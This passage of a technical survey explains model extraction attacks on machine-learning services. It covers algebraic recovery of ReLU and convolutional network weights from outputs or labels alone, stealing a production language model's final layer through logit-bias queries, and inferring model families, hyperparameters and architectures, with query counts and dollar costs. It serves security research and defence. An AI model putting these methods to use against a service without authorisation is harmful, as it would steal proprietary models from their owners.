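*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports one such attack on LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional layers. Using raw outputs, the attack recovered both layers in 42 hours with about 164 million queries, and the largest error in any parameter was about $6 \times 10^{-9}$. Because neurons in a convolutional layer share weights, the first layer's 4,704 neurons have only 150 different weights to recover, whereas a fully connected layer of that size would have 4.8 million. The figures exclude the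 fully connected layers that follow, which a complete copy would also need.

### Combining recovered weights with training

An attacker who recovers only some of the neurons could keep their weights fixed and learn the rest by training on the victim's answers. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Extraction meets Distillation*. For two victims trained on small photographs, their copies matched the victim's label on 56% and 58% of inputs. This was better than training alone, but far below the best substitutes for similar victims.

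The method is meant for a victim that returns only labels, but several stages of the experiments used the victim's gradients, hidden-layer outputs and even its true weights. The results suggest that partly recovered weights can be a useful starting point for training, but they don't demonstrate an attack that an outsider could carry out.

### The last layer of a language model

Attackers can sometimes recover one layer of a network that is far too large to extract completely. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its last step multiplies a list of internal values, $h$, by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

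$$\text{logits} = W h.$$

The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, but $h$ has only a few thousand values or fewer, so the logits are highly redundant. The attacker can exploit this redundancy without knowing how the rest of the model computes $h$.

Suppose there are four tokens and $h$ has two values. Three prompts might produce the logits $(3,1,4,5)$, $(1,2,3,0)$ and $(2,-1,1,5)$. The third list equals the first minus the second. Any further list would also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker can infer that $h$ has two values. In a real model, the attacker collects more lists of logits than $h$ has values and counts how many are independent.

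The attacker can also recover $W$ from the same lists, up to multiplication by an invertible matrix $G$. A model with $WG$ in its last layer and $G^{-1}h$ as its internal values would give identical outputs, so the attacker can't tell which version the model uses, just as the attacker on a ReLU network can't learn how each neuron is scaled.

OpenAI's service returned only the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to chosen tokens. The researchers used this to bring other tokens into the list and calculate their logits. For under 20 dollars, they extracted the final matrices of OpenAI's ada and babbage models and found that $h$ had 1,024 values in ada and 2,048 in babbage. They also determined the size of $h$ for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its whole matrix would cost under 2,000 dollars.

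With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, ada's final matrix has around 51 million entries, about 500 times as many parameters as the largest ReLU network in the table. Recovering it cost only a small fraction as much. A linear layer has no creases to find and no signs to determine, and one set of logits gives tens of thousands of equations. But the attacker gets only the last layer of the model and can't generate text with it.

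### Network size and assumptions

Complete extraction is far from working on the networks that companies use. The image classifier that Jagielski and colleagues copied by training has 193 million parameters, about 1,900 times as many as the largest network in the table. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion, about 1.7 million times as many as that network. Such models also contain components that aren't piecewise linear, so more computing power alone would not make the ReLU attack work on them.

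The attacks on complete ReLU networks also depend on three assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do:

- *The architecture is known.* The attacker uses the number of neurons in each layer to tell when a layer is complete. Some newer work, such as *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), tries to do without this knowledge.
- *The victim returns raw outputs at high precision.* The attack subtracts numbers that are almost equal, so small rounding errors matter. If the example network rounded its outputs to one decimal place, the measured jumps along $x$ and $y$ would both be 10 instead of 6 and 12, and the ratio of the weights would be wrong. Rounding is not a complete defence, however, because an attacker can take larger steps, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model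 Extraction*, point out.
- *The attacker can send any real-valued input.* The attack needs tiny steps around each critical point and often inputs far outside the normal range. Liu and colleagues searched values between $-1{,}000$ and $1{,}000$ for every pixel. A service that accepts only ordinary image files allows 256 brightness levels per colour channel, which rules out both the tiny steps and the extreme values.

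## Exact recovery of neural network weights from class labels alone

A network that returns only labels hides the slopes that attacks on raw outputs measure, but the shape of its decision boundary still reveals its weights. In 2026, researchers used that shape to copy small trained networks whose architecture they knew, making billions of queries for each copy.

### Dual points

At a critical point, a neuron switches on or off and the outputs begin to change at a different rate. An attacker who sees only labels observes no change at most of these points because the label stays the same. The label changes only at the decision boundary, where the two highest outputs are equal, whether or not a neuron switches there.

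The boundary has a shape, however. Between creases the network is linear, so the boundary is flat, and where it crosses a crease it usually bends. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, call an input that lies both on the decision boundary and at a neuron's critical point a *dual point*. (Carlini also led the 2020 attack on raw outputs, but with different co-authors.)

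Consider the network from the previous section again:

$$f(x,y) = \underbrace{2\,\text{ReLU}(3x-6y-3)}_{A} + \underbrace{\text{ReLU}(x+y-2)}_{B}.$$

Suppose the service reports "low" when $f$ is below 2, "medium" between 2 and 5, and "high" above 5. Where neuron A is inactive, the border between "low" and "medium" follows the line $x + y = 4$. At $(3,1)$ it meets A's crease and turns onto the line $7x - 11y = 10$. The border between "medium" and "high" turns at $(5,2)$, where it meets the same crease. The line through these two dual points is $x - 2y = 1$, which gives A's signature, $(1,-2,-1)$.

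The attacker finds such bends with line searches:

1. A line search between two differently labelled inputs gives a point on the boundary, and another search nearby gives a second point.
2. The attacker continues in a straight line through both points. The path stays on the boundary until the boundary bends away from it.
3. On each side of the bend, the attacker measures the boundary's tilt by stepping off it along one feature and searching for it along another. On the line $x + y = 4$, a step of 0.1 to the right requires a step of 0.1 down to get back. On $7x - 11y = 10$, it requires a step of 0.064 up.

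Given these tilts, the boundary's *normals*, the directions perpendicular to it, are $(1,1)$ and $(7,-11)$. They match the gradients on the two sides of A's crease. With raw outputs, the attacker subtracted one gradient from the other to get $(6,-12)$, which is proportional to A's weights. From labels, the attacker learns the gradients' directions but not their lengths, so they can't do this subtraction and need a second dual point of the same neuron.

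With three inputs, a first-layer neuron's crease is a plane, and the two flat pieces of boundary at a dual point meet in a line that lies in that plane. Many planes contain that line, so the attacker needs a line from another of the neuron's dual points to determine the right one. Two arbitrary lines in space almost never lie in a common plane, so the attacker can also test whether two dual points belong to the same neuron by checking whether their lines share a plane. The same reasoning works with thousands of inputs. For deeper layers, the attacker uses the layers already recovered, as in the attack on raw outputs, and combines more dual points per neuron.

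### From guessed signs to measured distances

Yi Chen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024). It needs only a polynomial number of queries, but its running time is exponential because it tries every combination of signs in a layer, where a neuron's sign determines which side of its crease it is active on. It extracted a network with about 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core. The network had that many parameters because it had many inputs. Carlini and colleagues report that none of the networks the attack was used on had more than four hidden neurons. The attack also handled only two classes.

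With raw outputs, an attacker can find a neuron's sign by comparing how much the output changes on either side of its crease. Carlini and colleagues, using only labels, compared distances instead. From a dual point, the attacker walks along the boundary in both directions until it bends again. On the active side, the target neuron's output changes along with those of its neighbours, so neurons in later layers receive larger changes and tend to switch sooner. The shorter walk is therefore usually on the active side. The attacker ignores bends caused by earlier layers, which it can recognise because those layers are already known.

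When the researchers looked inside a test network, they found that later neurons changed about 1.2 times as fast on the active side as on the inactive side. The active side was faster at 96% of dual points for an average neuron in the second layer, 82% for an average neuron in the third, and 59% for the hardest neuron in the third. The attacker therefore takes a majority vote across dual points. If the active side is faster at 65% of them, about 100 points give 99% confidence, but if it is faster at only 55%, about 1,000 are needed.

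### A large demonstration with inside help

Carlini and colleagues tested their method on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 935,370 parameters and four hidden layers. Three of the hidden layers had 256 neurons each, so trying every combination of signs would have meant testing $2^{256}$ possibilities for each of those layers. Zirui Chen and colleagues report that the method took about 16 hours to recover the signatures and 8.5 hours to recover the signs on a 256-core server.

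These times depend on information that an outsider wouldn't have:

- The researchers calculated the boundary's tilt from the network's own weights, which replaced most of the line searches.
- They knew which neuron each dual point belonged to, and left the time needed to work this out from their total.
- For the signs, they calculated exact normals and observed directly when neurons switched.
- They attacked each layer as if they had already recovered all the earlier ones perfectly.

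The test supports the mathematics of each step on a fairly large network, but it was not an extraction from labels alone.

Grouping dual points by neuron was the most serious omission. The original method compares every pair of points, so ten times as many points require a hundred times as many comparisons. Each comparison also checks whether hundreds of vectors are independent, which takes work proportional to the cube of the layer's width. A deep layer can require a million points because some of the neurons feeding it are rarely active. Carlini and colleagues expected the grouping to take weeks for a million points. Chen and colleagues timed single comparisons on their own computer and estimated that it would take about 94 years for 100,000 points in the first layer of the same network.

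### Faster grouping

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues removed most of this work by using the normals the attacker has already measured. Even without the lengths of the two gradients, the attacker knows that a neuron's weights lie in the plane containing the two normals at each of its dual points. If two dual points belong to the same neuron, their planes share the direction of its weights, so the four normals are linearly dependent. The attacker can therefore check four vectors instead of hundreds.

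An even faster test estimates the weights from a single dual point. The attacker takes the normal on the active side and removes its component along the other normal. At $(3,1)$, this turns $(7,-11)$ into $(9,-9)$, about 18 degrees from A's true weights. The estimate is much better in wide layers, where unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. The attacker doesn't know which side is active, so they calculate an estimate for each possibility and compare the estimates from different dual points. Once the attacker has assigned a point to a group, they don't compare it again.

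Grouping 2,000 points this way took about a minute. Chen and colleagues extrapolated from a run with 200 points that the original method would have needed 847 hours. The fast estimate was less reliable on a network with 64 neurons per layer, so they used the four-vector test for that network's middle layers.

They then ran the attack on three networks, with different amounts of inside help:

| Victim | Recovered | Queries | Hours | Inside help |
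|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-input network, layer 1 | All 64 signatures | 21 million | 0.05 | None |
| 64-input network, layer 2 | All 64 signatures | 1.8 billion | 4.2 | True weights of layer 1 |
| 64-input network, layer 3 | 26 of 64 signatures | 4.9 billion | 6.6 | True weights of layers 1 and 2 |
| CIFAR-10 network, layer 1 | All 256 signatures | 7 million | 6.4 | Gradients |
| CIFAR-10 network, layer 2 | 238 of 256 signatures | 7 million | 4.2 | Gradients and true weights of layer 1 |
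| LeNet-5, both convolutional layers | All weights | 2.1 billion | 12.65 | None |

The 64-input network had four hidden layers, and the researchers stopped partway through the third to keep the comparison with the older method practical. They used only labels to find the dual points, group them and calculate the signatures. However, they supplied the true weights of earlier layers because the distance-based method had given some wrong signs in deep layers. An attacker without those weights could not have continued after such errors. The CIFAR-10 query counts are low because the researchers took the gradients from inside the network.

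The attack on LeNet-5 had no such help and relied at each layer on weights it had already recovered. Because neurons in a convolutional layer share weights, dual points of different neurons give equations for the same unknowns. Chen and colleagues therefore grouped points by shared weights instead of by neuron. An earlier label-only attack on a version of LeNet-5 with a different kind of pooling grouped points by neuron and took 191 hours for the second layer alone.

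The largest error in any weight was about $10^{-11}$. The label-only attack used about 13 times as many queries as the attack on LeNet-5's raw outputs but finished in less than a third of the time. Its queries would cost about a million dollars at Google's minimum price from 2016. As with the raw-output attack, the result does not cover the fully connected layers that follow.

### Neurons that almost never switch

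Carlini and colleagues describe their attack as polynomial in queries and time. Their argument assumes that an attacker can find dual points for every neuron without too many queries. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) shows that this assumption becomes less realistic as networks get deeper.

The researchers trained ten 20-layer networks, five on handwritten digits and five on pictures of clothing, and measured how often each neuron was active on random inputs. The probability of the rarest neuron state in each layer, whether active or inactive, fell exponentially with depth. The researchers also collected a million dual points and found that each neuron's share was proportional to the chance that two random inputs put it in different states. A neuron that is inactive on one input in a million therefore yields almost no dual points.

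*Dead* neurons, which are always inactive, do no harm, since the copy doesn't need them. *Persistent* neurons, which are always active, are a serious problem. Suppose a first-layer neuron computes $P = \text{ReLU}(x + y + 100)$ and every normal input lies between $-10$ and 10. The sum is always positive, so $P$ has no crease in that range. Now suppose a neuron in the next layer computes

$$P - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x-2y-1) - 90,$$

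which equals $x + y + 10 - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x-2y-1)$ for all normal inputs. An attacker who has missed $P$ will try to explain this neuron using $\text{ReLU}(x-2y-1)$ alone. No choice of weight and bias can work, because $x + y$ also affects where the neuron switches. The error then spreads to later layers, and Ito and colleagues show that even exact arithmetic doesn't remove it.

Their solution, *cross-layer extraction*, uses the dual points of the next layer, which are easier to find. A persistent neuron passes its sum on unchanged, so the attacker can treat its contribution as a direct link from the layer before it. In the example, the attacker would recover the terms $x + y + 10$ without seeing $P$ switch. The copy then gives the right output as long as $P$ remains active. The method can also count a layer's persistent and dead neurons.

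This makes the original claim of polynomial time doubtful for deep networks, but less so for shallow ones. The network that Carlini and colleagues attacked had four hidden layers, and they expected normally trained networks to have few neurons that the attack cannot recover. The measured probabilities also depend on how the random inputs were chosen. An attacker who searches for inputs that switch a particular neuron might do better than random sampling, although no search can succeed if the neuron never switches.

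### Complete copies of trained networks

Carlini and colleagues later added to their paper a complete label-only extraction of an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They had made the weights within each hidden layer perpendicular to one another and set the biases so that every neuron was active about half the time. Ordinary training doesn't produce such networks, and this design makes the signs much easier to find, because at dual points where all earlier neurons are active, moving away on the inactive side does not affect later neurons.

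In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo reported the first complete label-only extraction of trained networks with several hidden layers, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They replaced the walk along the boundary because it is fragile when the attacker sees only labels. Small errors in the measured tilt can look like bends, large steps can miss real bends, and the attacker must measure the tilt again after each bend from an earlier layer.

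Their method instead finds signs from the normals. At $(3,1)$ in the small example, the two normals are $(1,1)$ and $(7,-11)$. B's weights are also $(1,1)$, so B alone accounts for the boundary on the first side, and A must be inactive there. A contributes to the normal on the other side. This test works well in the first layer, where there are usually many more inputs than neurons.

In deeper layers, the other neurons together can often account for both normals. In that case, the attacker measures how closely each normal lines up with the target neuron's signature, in either direction, after correcting for the distortion from earlier layers. The normal on the active side lines up more closely on average. This takes no new queries because the attacker already measured the normals to find the signatures.

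The researchers compared the two methods on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 dual points per neuron. The new method found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers. The distance-based method found 337, even though the researchers gave it access to the network's internals. They then corrected the new method's four errors by checking which normals the other neurons could explain.

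They also had to reject false signatures. Some came from neurons in later layers, as in the attacks on raw outputs. Others arise only when the attacker has just labels. Several dual points can lie on the same flat piece of the decision boundary when seen from a hidden layer, and the attacker may mistake that piece for a neuron's crease. The researchers detected these cases by checking whether the signature matched one of the measured normals. They used cross-layer extraction to recover weights that cannot be determined from any dual point of the target neuron. Missing weights of this kind had reduced the coverage of Liu and colleagues' raw-output attack.

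The four victim networks classified digits or clothing. Each had 784 inputs, four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and about 14,000 parameters. None had persistent neurons. The attack recovered every neuron that was active on more than 1% of random inputs, and the copies gave the same label as the victims on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs. These inputs were noise, so the figures don't measure how often the copies would agree with the victims on real images of digits or clothing.

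The attacker used nearly all the queries to collect dual points. Each point took about 265,000 queries because the attacker had to measure the boundary's tilt along all 784 inputs on both sides of the bend. The networks with four hidden layers required 20,000 dual points and 5.3 billion queries, and those with six required 400,000 dual points and 106 billion queries. At Google's minimum price from 2016, these attacks would cost about $2.7 million and $53 million, respectively.

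Retraining on labels is far cheaper for an attacker who only wants predictions. Pal and colleagues made a close copy of a different digit classifier with 30,000 queries, which would cost 15 dollars at the same price per query.

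## When the attacker does not know the family, the architecture or the features

An attacker who doesn't know the victim model's formula can't solve for its parameters, but can still train a flexible model on its outputs. This often gives a good approximation, but not a guaranteed exact copy. Attackers can also work out some of the missing information by making extra queries, because a model's outputs depend on its family, architecture and the way the service prepares its inputs.

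### Proper and improper extraction

Tramèr and colleagues call an extraction *proper* if the copy belongs to the same model family as the victim and *improper* if it doesn't. The models an attacker considers in a proper extraction always include a perfect copy, although the attacker may fail to find it, while those considered in an improper extraction may not include one.

Suppose the loan service approves an applicant when

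$$(x_1-5)^2 + (x_2-5)^2 < 4,$$

where income $x_1$ and debts $x_2$ both range from 0 to 10, in tens of thousands of dollars. The approved applicants lie inside a circle. An attacker who knows that the rule is quadratic can recover it from five suitable boundary points.

An attacker who assumes a linear rule can match the victim on at most 87.4% of inputs, however many queries they make. The victim approves only inputs inside the circle, which covers 12.6% of the possible inputs. Any straight boundary that approves part of the circle also approves a larger area outside it, so the linear copy with the highest fidelity rejects every input.

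In this example, the choice of features matters as much as the choice of model family. The rule expands to $10x_1 + 10x_2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2 > 46$, which is linear in $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. An attacker who adds the squares of income and debt as features can therefore copy the circle exactly with a linear classifier.

Improper extraction can also be exact if the copy's family can express the victim's function. A logistic regression can reproduce the predictions of a Naive Bayes model with yes-or-no features, because both have linear log-odds. A ReLU network can reproduce any linear score with two hidden neurons, since $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z) = z$.

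A large neural network is the natural choice for an attacker who knows nothing about the target's model family. With enough neurons in a single hidden layer, a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. But this result only shows that suitable weights exist. It doesn't establish how many queries the attacker needs or whether training will find those weights.

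Tramèr and colleagues tested this approach by copying their softmax regression for census records with a neural network that had 1,000 hidden neurons and 111,005 parameters. With 5,300 queries, the copy agreed with the victim on 99.5% of labels, and its probabilities were off by about 0.01. An earlier softmax copy had matched the labels perfectly after 530 queries, with probabilities off by less than one part in ten million.

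The network did worse with ten times as many queries partly because it had so many parameters. Each answer gives four independent equations, so 5,300 answers give only 21,200 equations for 111,005 unknowns. Many different networks fit those answers but disagree on other inputs. A lender would hardly notice the difference between the two copies, and the larger attack would still cost only $2.65 at Google's minimum price. An attacker who wants the victim's parameters can't get them from the network, because its weights don't correspond to the victim's.

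### Copying text classifiers with a neural network

In 2017, Shi, Sagduyu and Grushin tested improper extraction on two text classifiers, a Naive Bayes model and a support vector machine. They split Reuters-21578, a public collection of news articles, in half. The attacker sent articles from the first half to the victim, trained a neural network on the returned labels, and compared the two models' labels on the second half. With 859 training articles, the network disagreed with the Naive Bayes model on about 2.1% of articles and with the support vector machine on about 2.6%. Disagreement fell as the number of training articles grew.

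The researchers found that Naive Bayes and support vector machines could not reliably copy the neural network in the reverse attack. They explained the difference by noting that a sufficiently complex network can approximate any function.

That explanation accounts for the successful direction better than for the failed one. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so it need not be a lack of flexibility that stops it from copying a network. The cause could be the choice of kernel, its settings or the number of articles. Naive Bayes training counts how often each feature occurs in each class and doesn't try to minimise disagreement with the labels, so the classifier can miss a rule that its own formula could express. Separating these causes would require varying the kernel, the settings and the number of queries in both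 directions.

The overall disagreement could also be low simply because most articles got the same label. Later work by some of the same researchers avoids this problem by reporting results for each class separately.

Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, attacked DatumBox, a commercial text-analysis service, without knowing which family of classifier it used. DatumBox labelled each text as subjective or objective and returned no score. The researchers sent it 10,000 public tweets, which took at least ten days because a free account allowed 1,000 calls a day. They described each tweet by its counts of the 2,000 most common words, trained a network with two hidden layers of 60 neurons on half the tweets, and tested it on the other half. The network disagreed with DatumBox on 12.8% of the tweets that DatumBox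 labelled subjective and 12.9% of those it labelled objective.

These errors are much larger than in the 2017 experiment, although the attacker had almost six times as many training labels. The experiment can't show why, but the service may use a more complicated model, or it may use word order or rare words, which the attacker's features leave out. If the service gives different labels to two tweets with the same word counts, no copy built on those counts can match both.

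The researchers then tried to make fewer calls to the service. They trained a small network on 100 labelled tweets and used it to score new ones. As in adaptive retraining, they sent the service only the tweets whose scores were close to the network's threshold. The table gives the disagreement on subjective tweets, then on objective ones.

| Training tweets | Additional tweets chosen near the threshold | Additional tweets chosen at random |
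|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.8%, 30.8% | 33.8%, 30.8% |
| 324 | 28.4%, 26.9% | 31.1%, 30.8% |
| 679 | 24.3%, 23.1% | 29.7%, 30.8% |
| 1,107 | 18.9%, 19.2% | 31.1%, 30.8% |

Choosing uncertain tweets clearly helped, but the test set had only 100 tweets. The percentages imply that the service labeled 74 of them subjective and 26 objective. The best copy disagreed with the service on 19 tweets, and the copy trained on randomly chosen tweets disagreed on 31. A copy that called every tweet subjective would have disagreed on only 26, although all of those would have been objective tweets.

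Shi and colleagues also chose the network's settings to minimise disagreement on the test tweets, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new tweets. The experiment shows that an attacker can partly copy a text classifier of unknown family with about 1,200 calls, including those used for testing, but not that the copy would be accurate enough to replace the service.

### Misleading a model takes less than copying it

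An attacker who only wants to get one input past a classifier can often use a poor copy from the wrong family. In the example with the circle, a linear copy that approves everyone who earns more than 30,000 dollars agrees with the victim on only 42.6% of inputs. But a rejected applicant who earns 25,000 dollars and owes 50,000 can still use it to get approved. Reporting an income just above 30,000 moves the input into the circle, where the victim approves it. The linear copy that rejects everyone has twice the fidelity, but the applicant can't use it to find a change that would help.

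A copy used for evasion only has to indicate correctly which way to change a given input and roughly how far. Tramèr and colleagues note that theory and experiments support the view that evasion is easier than extraction, and they cite the substitute models of Papernot and colleagues, which were inaccurate but effective.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's platforms. They used logistic regressions as substitutes instead of neural networks. Amazon's model misclassified 96.2% of the adversarial examples and Google's misclassified 88.9%, although both models were about 92% accurate on ordinary digits. Amazon's service also used logistic regression, so that attack transferred within a single family. The attack on Google's model worked even though Google didn't disclose its training algorithm.

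*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extends the idea to transfer within and between families of classifiers: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers (which give an input the label of the most similar training examples) and ensembles that combine several models. It concludes that attackers can use adversarial examples made using a substitute model against classifiers that aren't neural networks.

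Transfer between families is plausible because models trained on the same task often rely on the same evidence. If most spam filters give weight to the same words, changing those words will affect many of them. But this is only a tendency, and if inputs altered to fool a copy also fool the victim, that is weak evidence that the copy is faithful, because large alterations can push an input across the boundaries of two models that otherwise have little in common.

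The substitute's architecture also matters less for crafting adversarial examples that transfer to the victim than for making an exact copy. Papernot and colleagues found that it had a limited effect on transfer as long as the substitute was at least about as complex as the victim.

### Extract and test

Instead of settling for the wrong family, an attacker can try several. Tramèr and colleagues call this *extract-and-test*:

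1. The attacker sends a set of queries and keeps some of the answers back for testing.
2. The attacker fits one candidate copy to the remaining answers for each family or setting under consideration.
3. The attacker compares each candidate's predictions with the answers kept back, and chooses the one that disagrees least.

Trying another candidate takes computing time but no further queries, because the attacker can reuse the same answers. This is less true of adaptive methods, in which the attacker uses the current copy to choose queries.

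The list of candidates is often short. Owners typically choose a setting such as the $\gamma$ of an RBF kernel from a standard range, so an attacker can try the same range. Similarly, for support vector machines with an unknown kernel, Reith and colleagues trained several copies at once, each with a different kernel.

A few queries can sometimes rule out a candidate. For example, a service might return probabilities for three classes, using either a softmax or a one-vs-rest model. The attacker holds all other features fixed, queries three equally spaced incomes, and calculates the logarithm of the ratio between the first two classes' probabilities. In a softmax model this log ratio is linear in income, so it changes by the same amount at each step, say from 0 to 1 to 2. With the same underlying scores, a one-vs-rest model gives 0, 0.38 and 0.57, and these unequal steps rule out softmax.

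Tramèr and colleagues used extract-and-test to fill gaps in Amazon's documentation. They guessed how the service worked, attempted an extraction based on the guess, and checked the result. They concluded that Amazon used softmax regression for problems with several classes, while BigML used one-vs-rest. BigML also added features to mark missing values, which Amazon didn't do.

A good match doesn't prove that the attacker has found the right family. The neural network that matched the census regression on 99.5% of labels would have passed most practical tests. An attacker who compares many candidates on a small set of answers may also pick one that matched by luck, so the final choice needs a check on fresh queries. If none of the candidates can express the victim's function, the method only finds the least inaccurate of them.

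### Recovering training settings

A *hyperparameter* is a setting that the owner or service chooses before training, such as the $\gamma$ of an RBF kernel. Another common one is the penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, which discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely.

In 2018, Wang and Gong showed how to calculate such a penalty from a trained model. Their method uses the fact that training usually stops near a minimum of a known function. In a regression with one weight and no threshold, for instance, training minimises

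$$\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

At the minimum the slope with respect to $w$ is zero, which gives

$$\lambda w = \sum_i x_i\,(y_i - w x_i).$$

Suppose the training examples are $(x,y) = (1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, and the trained weight is 1. The errors $y_i - wx_i$ are both 1, so the right-hand side is $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 3$, and $\lambda = 3$. A model with many weights gives one such equation per weight, all with the same unknown $\lambda$, so the attacker can reduce the effect of small errors by finding the $\lambda$ that best fits all the equations.

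The attacker needs to know the training data, the function that training minimises and the trained weights. If the service hides the weights, the attacker can first extract them, for example by equation solving. The attacker also needs the true scale of the weights, which labels alone don't reveal. If the attacker in the example believed the weight to be 2, the calculation would give $\lambda = -1$, which is impossible for a penalty. The method becomes unreliable if training stopped well before reaching the minimum.

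Few outsiders have the victim's training data, but the customer who uploaded it does. Finding a good $\lambda$ can require training many models, and a service may charge for that work. A customer could upload a small part of a data set, extract the $\lambda$ that the service chose, and then train on the full data elsewhere. Someone who only wants to copy predictions does not need $\lambda$, because the trained weights already determine every prediction.

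### Unknown features at Amazon

An attacker who knows the model's family may still not know what the model receives as input. Tramèr and colleagues faced this problem when they attacked models they had trained in their own Amazon account. They knew that Amazon used logistic regression and which raw inputs the service accepted, but the service transformed these inputs before passing them to the model.

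By default, Amazon turned each categorical feature into several yes-or-no features (*one-hot encoding*), which anyone who knows the possible values can reproduce. It sorted numeric values into bands by *quantile binning*, which puts equal numbers of training records in each band and gives each band its own yes-or-no feature. The attacker can't calculate the bands' edges without knowing how the training data are distributed.

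Suppose the loan service divides income into three bands. The attacker can recover the bands and their weights in three steps:

1. *Find the edges.* The attacker changes only the income and watches the returned probability, which stays constant within a band and jumps at its edge. If incomes of 20,000 and 45,000 dollars give different answers, a line search between them finds an edge at 30,000. A second search finds another at 60,000.
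2. *Find the threshold.* The attacker leaves out every feature. Amazon replaces the missing features with zeros, so the log-odds equal the model's threshold $\beta$, say $-1$.
3. *Find the weights.* The attacker specifies only the income. If the log-odds are $-0.5$, $0.5$ and $1.2$ in the three bands, the weights are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.2.

Incomplete queries are useful here because a complete query always activates one band of every numeric feature. The attacker can also reuse the first step's answers in the third step.

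The attack recovered models that agreed with the originals on every tested input:

| Data | Transformation by the service | Queries | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points in two rings | Binning | 278 | 28 | $0.03 |
| Iris flowers | Binning | 644 | 68 | $0.07 |
| Handwritten digits | None | 650 | 70 | $0.07 |
| Income in census records | Binning and one-hot encoding | 1,485 | 149 | $0.15 |

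The digit model serves as a comparison because the researchers had switched binning off. Extracting it took 650 queries, the usual one per parameter. The census income model needed the most queries, but even that attack took less than three minutes.

The edges also reveal something about the training records. If three income bands contain equal numbers of applicants from the training data and the first ends at 30,000 dollars, a third of those applicants earned less than that.

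This attack depends on scores. An attacker who saw only labels would detect a move between bands only when it crossed the decision boundary, and so would miss most edges. Even with scores, the search can miss an edge between bands with nearly the same weight, but this has little effect on predictions.

Other transformations can be easier to handle. If a service rescales income before using a linear model, the attacker can treat the rescaling as part of the weight. Tramèr and colleagues expected that attackers could also work out common ways of turning text into features or combining several features into one, but didn't test this.

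In all these cases, the attacker at least knew which raw inputs the model used. But a lender trying to copy a loan service's model might not know that the service also looks up an applicant's record with other banks. Two applicants who look identical to the lender could then get different scores, and no function of the known features would reproduce both. The lender would notice that something was missing, but couldn't identify or control it by changing the known inputs.

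### Convolutional networks of unknown architecture

The exact attacks on ReLU networks normally require the attacker to know the architecture. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* had already shown that a sequence of queries can reveal properties of a network such as its architecture and training procedure. Knowing these properties made adversarial examples more effective, but an exact copy requires every detail of the architecture to be right.

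In September 2026, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* presented a way to recover these details for convolutional networks. To describe a convolutional layer, the attacker needs to know the size of its filters (grids of weights shared across the image), how many filters it has, how far they move at each step (the *stride*), whether the network adds zeros around the image (*padding*), and how the layer pools neighbouring values.

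The attack reads all of this from the signatures that existing attacks already recover at critical points. A neuron in a convolutional layer sees only the part of the image under its filter, so its signature is zero everywhere else. Consider a single row of eight pixels and a filter with weights $(1,-2,3)$:

- *Filter size.* One critical point gives the signature $(0,0,2,-4,6,0,0,0)$. Three neighbouring entries are non-zero, so the filter is three pixels wide.
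- *Stride and number of filters.* Another gives $(0,-1,2,-3,0,0,0,0)$. The non-zero entries have the same ratios, so they come from the same filter. They start one pixel earlier, which shows that the filter moves one pixel at a time. Signatures with different ratios would indicate another filter.
- *Padding.* A third gives $(-2,3,0,0,0,0,0,0)$. The first weight is missing because the filter extends past the edge of the image, which can happen only if the network adds zeros there.
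- *Max pooling.* A fourth gives $(0,1,-3,5,-3,0,0,0)$. This is the difference between two copies of the filter, one pixel apart. It arises where two neighbouring values tie for the maximum, so the layer must use max pooling. If the copies are never more than one step apart, the pooling window covers two values.

Average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean, produces no such ties. The attacker detects it from the next layer's signatures, which give equal weight to all the values in one pooling window. The signature of a neuron in a fully connected layer covers the whole image, so a smaller signature shows that the layer is convolutional.

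Critical points from deeper layers have signatures that combine several positions of the filter, so the attack removes these points by checking the shape of each signature and whether its weights have the same ratios as those at other points. The method works with either raw outputs or labels, since critical points and dual points give the same signatures.

The researchers combined the method with existing attacks and tested the combination on two small networks, one of them a variant of LeNet-5. Both had two convolutional layers with $5 \times 5$ filters and max pooling. The attack recovered both architectures exactly, whether it used raw outputs or labels, and it recovered the weights as precisely as when the attacker knew the architecture in advance.

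Recovering all the parameters of one of these networks from raw outputs took about 1.46 million queries and 159 seconds. Identifying the architecture used about 214,000 of those queries and 17 of those seconds, but it added no queries to the total because the attacker had to collect the same points anyway. At Google's minimum price, all the queries together would cost about $730.

The two networks had the same filter size, stride, padding and pooling, so they were a limited test of whether the method could tell architectures apart. The researchers therefore built a third network with three deliberately different convolutional layers:

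| Layer | Filter size | Stride | Padding | Number of filters | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
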